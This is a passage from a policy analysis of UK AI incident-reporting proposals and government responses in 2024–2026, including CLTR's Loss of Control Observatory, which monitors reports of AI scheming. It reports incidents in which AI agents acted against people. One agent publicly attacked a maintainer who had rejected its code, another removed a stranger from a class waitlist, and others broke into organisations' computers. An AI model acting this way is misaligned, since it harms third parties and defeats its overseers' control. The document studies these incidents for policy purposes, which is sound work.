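CLTR discussed compulsory reporting in its September 2025 report, "Preparing for AI security incidents". It covers major emergencies, such as an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure, and the AI bill the government was then expected to introduce. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary by Nathan Gevao of the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes CLTR's finding that the government lacks "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Existing safeguards depended heavily on voluntary commitments by AI companies, which CLTR called "imperfect and fragile".

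CLTR wanted the bill to require AI companies to report serious incidents to the government, and to give the government emergency powers to obtain information from the companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. None of these measures was among the three steps it proposed in 2024. The reporting duty was part of a wider plan for the government to learn about threats early, have companies and departments manage known threats, rehearse its response with the leading developers, and act quickly in a crisis. CLTR also called for a published national AI security strategy, modelled on the UK's biological security strategy.

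The Future Society, a non-profit, observes of American policy that "reporting is not response". Learning within an hour that an AI agent is attacking a power company is of little use if nobody can order the developer to shut the agent down. But restricting a foundation model would also cut off the hospitals and businesses that rely on it, so the government would need to know who those users were before imposing a restriction. Regular rehearsals would be a good way to find out.

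The 2025 plan is stronger than the 2024 one but covers different kinds of incident. A duty designed for security emergencies might not apply to a companion app that encourages a suicide, and almost certainly would not apply to a faulty summary of a medical letter. CLTR would need both plans to cover the four classes of incident that Shaffer Shane listed in 2024.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

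The nearest thing to the pilot database is CLTR's own Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds. It looks for cases in which AI systems act against their users' wishes or hide what they are doing. It focuses mainly on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the system's users or developers did not intend. CLTR has no power to demand information from AI companies, so it collects what their users post on X.

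Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a program that searches for posts that mention AI alongside words suggesting deception, disobedience or alarm, and that include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it collected almost 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model discarded about 95 per cent of them. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the remaining 183,420, including any screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. A score of 5 means the post contains clear evidence and a mundane explanation is less plausible than one related to scheming. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents with a score of at least 5.

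They tested the scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. Claude agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but the researchers chose those posts to include examples of each kind of behaviour, while fewer than one in 200 posts in the full collection qualified. Even if Claude wrongly flagged only a small share of the rest, those errors could make up many of the incidents. Claude also features in several of the incidents it scored.

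Almost three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh wrote about the episode, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for such an attack. Having information from both sides makes the evidence unusually good, and an investigator would have tried to obtain roughly the same material.

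Most posts offer one user's account and a screenshot. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class in Australia to give its user the place. The agent may have been scheming, or it may have taken an instruction to get a place too literally. An investigator could read the agent's logs and repeat the request, which a reader on X cannot do. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove scheming in any single incident and that users can fake screenshots.

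The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 in the year to late August, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on CLTR's figures. The OECD's monitor logged press coverage of the July total as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The word "record" is doubtful, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues had already counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, a slightly higher daily rate than July's. Unless CLTR has since changed its method, June had unusually few incidents and July returned to the level of early spring.

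The more striking rise came earlier, between October and March, when monthly incidents increased almost fivefold but posts that passed the first filter rose by only 70 per cent. More talk about scheming cannot easily explain the whole increase. The researchers acknowledge that people were also giving AI agents much more work, which could explain some of the rise, and that users may have become better at documenting what went wrong.

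The Observatory finds incidents that newspapers ignore. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), while the Observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July alone. Most people who report these incidents are software developers, whose losses tend to be files and databases. The invented benefits case would appear there only if the official posted a claimant's medical details on X. Companies' confidentiality rules keep other cases out, which is one reason CLTR regards the Observatory's count as an underestimate.

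Researchers also want AI companies themselves to have a duty to look out for serious incidents of this kind and report them. The companies could report how often their systems behaved properly, which cannot be worked out from a collection of posts. AISI could calculate this for its own cybersecurity exercise because it had records of every run.

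## What government and Parliament have taken up since 2024

By December 2026 the British government had come to support the idea of AI incident reporting, but no UK law yet gave AI developers a general duty to report incidents. Ministers had promised to consider new reporting rules, and a Commons committee had recommended making reporting mandatory.

These steps are limited evidence of CLTR's influence. A minister's announcement or a committee's recommendation is not yet a working measure, and even a working measure that resembles CLTR's proposals may have other origins. Many other people were calling for incident reporting in 2024. In the summer of 2026, the public learned that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, which was a more persuasive argument for incident reporting than any policy paper.

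### What the UK had already agreed to

The UK endorsed the monitoring of AI incidents a month before CLTR's paper came out. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps that would help countries reach a common scientific understanding of AI safety.

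This commitment was weak, because the leaders agreed only that their steps "may include" such monitoring. They did not settle who would do it or by when, and they were discussing cooperation between scientists rather than duties on companies. Still, Shaffer Shane was asking the government to act on something it already supported in principle.

CLTR had made a similar case in August 2023, in a briefing with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security that called for "a model reporting and information sharing regime between AI developers and regulators". PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, quoted the briefing in its January 2026 evidence to MPs on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers now want to use for AI incidents. CLTR's ideas therefore reached Parliament's work on the bill through the older briefing rather than the 2024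 report.

### The three recommendations

Shaffer Shane called adding an incident section to the ATRS "low-hanging fruit", but it was not among the measures that ministers announced in the autumn of 2026. The government has paid more attention to attacks on its systems than to mistakes made by its own AI. In October it extended two pilots in which frontier AI had helped to find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The pilots are a good use of AI, but they won't show whether a department's language model is leaving epilepsy out of disability claims.

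An attack in late November on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), one of the largest departments in Whitehall, led to a response closer to what CLTR wanted. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, thought the speed and nature of the attack pointed to AI tools. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes how he ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, an expert review to find lessons for the rest of government, and a check of every department's cyber defences. Shaffer Shane wanted such investigations and shared lessons to be routine, but these required an order from the prime minister.

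CLTR also recommended that DSIT ask regulators where the worst gaps in reporting were. DSIT had asked regulators to publish their plans for AI in February 2024, before the paper came out. The closest later commitment was to help regulators "boost their capabilities". Narayan (2026) repeated it in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from April, while explaining that the government still wanted existing regulators to deal with most AI at the point of use. Training regulators' staff may well be worthwhile, but it is different from asking them where the gaps in reporting are.

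Parliament has done more of this work than the government. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, received over 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions, with regulators among the witnesses. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators responsible for some AI harms and nobody coordinating them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew up its own list of gaps two months later. DSIT could have built a reporting scheme around such findings, but a select committee can only publish them and press ministers to act.

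The government has made the most progress on the final recommendation, for staff to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents. After the agent incidents of summer 2026, it announced an "agentic AI incident response capability", according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). *Computer Weekly* compared this to first responders for cyberattacks. In October, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyberattacks, were still working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office acknowledged that such an incident could spread faster and further than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that dealing with one would require new expertise.

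The government has not announced a general database of AI incidents, but the National Cyber Security Centre does receive reports of AI-assisted attacks. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that organisations had reported more of these attacks to the centre that month than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). This is roughly how CLTR hoped incident reports would work, with news of a change reaching the prime minister within weeks. Burnham gave no totals, though, and some of the rise could be due to victims becoming quicker to suspect AI.

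AISI uses public money to fund one ongoing collection of AI incidents, CLTR's Loss of Control Observatory. The funding shows that AISI values CLTR's research, but it is weak evidence that the 2024 paper changed policy, because CLTR recommended in the paper that officials receive reports directly.

### The lapsed AI law and the end of DSIT

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. Rough notes that the government had still not introduced such a law by October 2026. In 2025, CLTR wanted to add a reporting duty and emergency powers to the planned bill, but Keir Starmer's government never published it.

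Impatience was growing in Parliament before Starmer left office. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one peer complained that ministers were passing broad legislation on cyber security but "have hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer blamed this partly on a fear of impeding growth.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers one new power over AI, which lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content. According to Rough, they had not used it by mid-October. The power does not oblige anyone to report an incident unless ministers make regulations requiring it.

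Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished DSIT while appointing his first cabinet. The government explained in a statement to the House of Lords that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). It wanted every department to deal with them.

DSIT's AI work went to three departments. Koopman (2026) reports in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet took over AISI and AI adoption in the civil service. The business department took over AI growth, investment and infrastructure. Cyber security and digital government went to the culture department, now the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The AI minister, who now attends Cabinet, works for both the prime minister's office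 and the business department, and a taskforce under Lord Vallance leads on overall strategy. Nearly two months after the change, ministers admitted that a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department.

This makes CLTR's plan harder to carry out, since all three recommendations were addressed to one department. The Government Digital Service, which runs the ATRS, is now in the culture department, while AISI, which would want to study the reports, is in the prime minister's office. Ball points out that the digital service owed much of its early success to the Cabinet Office, which could force reluctant departments to cooperate. The culture department has much less influence in Whitehall, and few departments will want to publish their AI systems' mistakes.

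The move brings AISI closer to the prime minister, and Burnham made use of that in November. But the same office is also responsible for getting civil servants to use AI, so, like DSIT before it, it has a reason not to look for failures.

### The measures of autumn 2026

In early October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, for openDemocracy, that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its AI rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, on 12 October, ministers announced that they would consider how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

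They intend to do this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules around it. The bill updates Britain's network security regulations, tightening the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water and extending them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations it covers would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Parliament did not finish the bill in one session and carried it over to the next. When an MP asked in May 2026 whether ministers would amend it to deal with AI, a minister replied that it already covered data centres and that they would keep the matter "under review", according to Westminster Brief. By October ministers were prepared to "explore" strengthening it, including against loss of control.

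PauseAI UK had argued in January that the bill would be poor at catching AI failures because it judges an incident's seriousness by its effects, such as how many users it disrupted, for how long and over how wide an area. If an AI system that schedules maintenance for a water company failed in a way nobody had seen before, but engineers stepped in before many customers lost water, the incident would count as small. The regulator might never hear of it, and an electricity company using the same model would get no warning.

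PauseAI UK proposed that an incident should also count as significant if it involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, even if someone prevented the damage. The national cyber incident team would then have to pass the technical details to AISI within 72 hours. Companies would find it hard to judge whether a failure is new, because a water company can't know what has already gone wrong at an electricity company. To address this, PauseAI UK proposed a shared register of known failures and a rule that companies should report when in doubt, which would probably produce many reports of ordinary software trouble. Still, without some link to AISI, the government's best experts on AI behaviour would depend on companies choosing to tell them.

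The October announcement includes near misses but leaves ministers to settle the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". "Operators" most likely means the hospitals and utilities that the bill regulates. A hospital can report that an AI agent got into its network, but it has no access to the developer's logs and may not know whose agent it was.

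In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Narayan said that early laws to protect children in mills had achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four factory inspectors to enforce them. That is a good argument for CLTR's third recommendation. Australia's slow handling of OpenAI's email also showed the need for people ready to act on reports.

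On 13 October, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, then from four leading AI companies, and finally from AISI and senior officials. The MPs were not reassured, and Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said afterwards that officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". His statement appears in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), which also announced that MPs would test the proposed protections against evidence of how companies report incidents.

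The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report on 18 November. It lists ten gaps, with recommendations to the government on each, and the sixth is the lack of mandatory incident reporting. AISI's work relies on voluntary cooperation, which the committee warns cannot guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. Several of the other gaps also affect reporting, including weak protection for whistleblowers, weak controls on companies' internal use of models, and the lack of a power to halt a model. The committee's list is therefore closer to CLTR's 2025 plan than to the modest steps CLTR proposed in 2024.

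Burnham went further on 30 November than ministers had in October. He gave the Liaison Committee four principles for keeping AI under human control, including that developers should be open about what they know and "report incidents rapidly". Unlike the October plan, this makes the companies that have the logs responsible for reporting. But Burnham presented the principles as the start of a discussion with other countries, and did not announce a British law to enforce them. He hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

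The same day, the government promised to amend the cyber bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. The Prime Minister's Office also pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for work that includes testing frontier AI and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

Those involved have given their own explanations for these steps. Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed many of those in the committee's report. Burnham said his intervention came from conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and from AISI, which had written to him the day before to say that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Rough presents the incident response capability as a reaction to the summer's agent incidents. CLTR may still have had some influence in private, since AISI funds its work and Shaffer Shane used to work at DSIT,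 but this is a guess, and the resemblance between its recommendations and the government's plans does not prove it.

### What the measures would cover

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who would report what |
|---|---|---|
| Existing network security regulations | Law | Operators of essential services: significant disruption |
| AI powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Law, but unused by mid-October | Nobody, unless ministers make regulations requiring it |
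| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament | Essential services, data centres and IT providers: serious attacks, within 24 hours |
| Extending the bill to government services | Ministers promise a review | Public bodies: serious attacks |
| Reporting of AI incidents and near misses | Ministers are considering it | Probably operators of essential services |
| Rapid reporting by AI developers | Burnham's proposal for an international agreement | Developers: incidents, not yet defined |
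| Mandatory incident reporting | Recommended by a Commons committee | Probably developers of frontier AI |
| An AI bill and a new regulator | Recommended by the Joint Committee on Human Rights | Not settled |

Most of these measures deal with cyber security or with the most capable AI models. They are suited to incidents involving the misaligned agents on Shaffer Shane's list and some kinds of misuse, but would cover even those only partly. If an American company's agent broke into a British hospital, for example, the hospital might have to report it under the bill. Perhaps nobody would have to report a break-in at a small software firm, unless Burnham's principle became a binding duty on developers.

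The reporting gap is wider for public services because the bill does not yet cover government services. Even if it did, departments would only have to report attacks, not bad decisions like those in the Dutch benefits scandal or the invented case of the medical letters.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights is more concerned with harm of this sort. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect people from ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good cause. It wants an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 recommendations, including a duty of due diligence on both developers and the organisations that use their systems.

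A regulator could give people somewhere to complain, but the committee also found that people often don't know AI is affecting them. Departments do know when they are using AI, which is the best reason to make them record their own incidents, as CLTR suggested in its first recommendation.

The new measures cover AI companions the least. A chatbot that encourages a suicide falls outside the cyber rules and might not run on a frontier model. Ministers might be able to use their new power over illegal AI-generated content, since encouraging suicide is a crime in England. They would have to write a reporting duty into the regulations and decide how a company should find out that a user has died.
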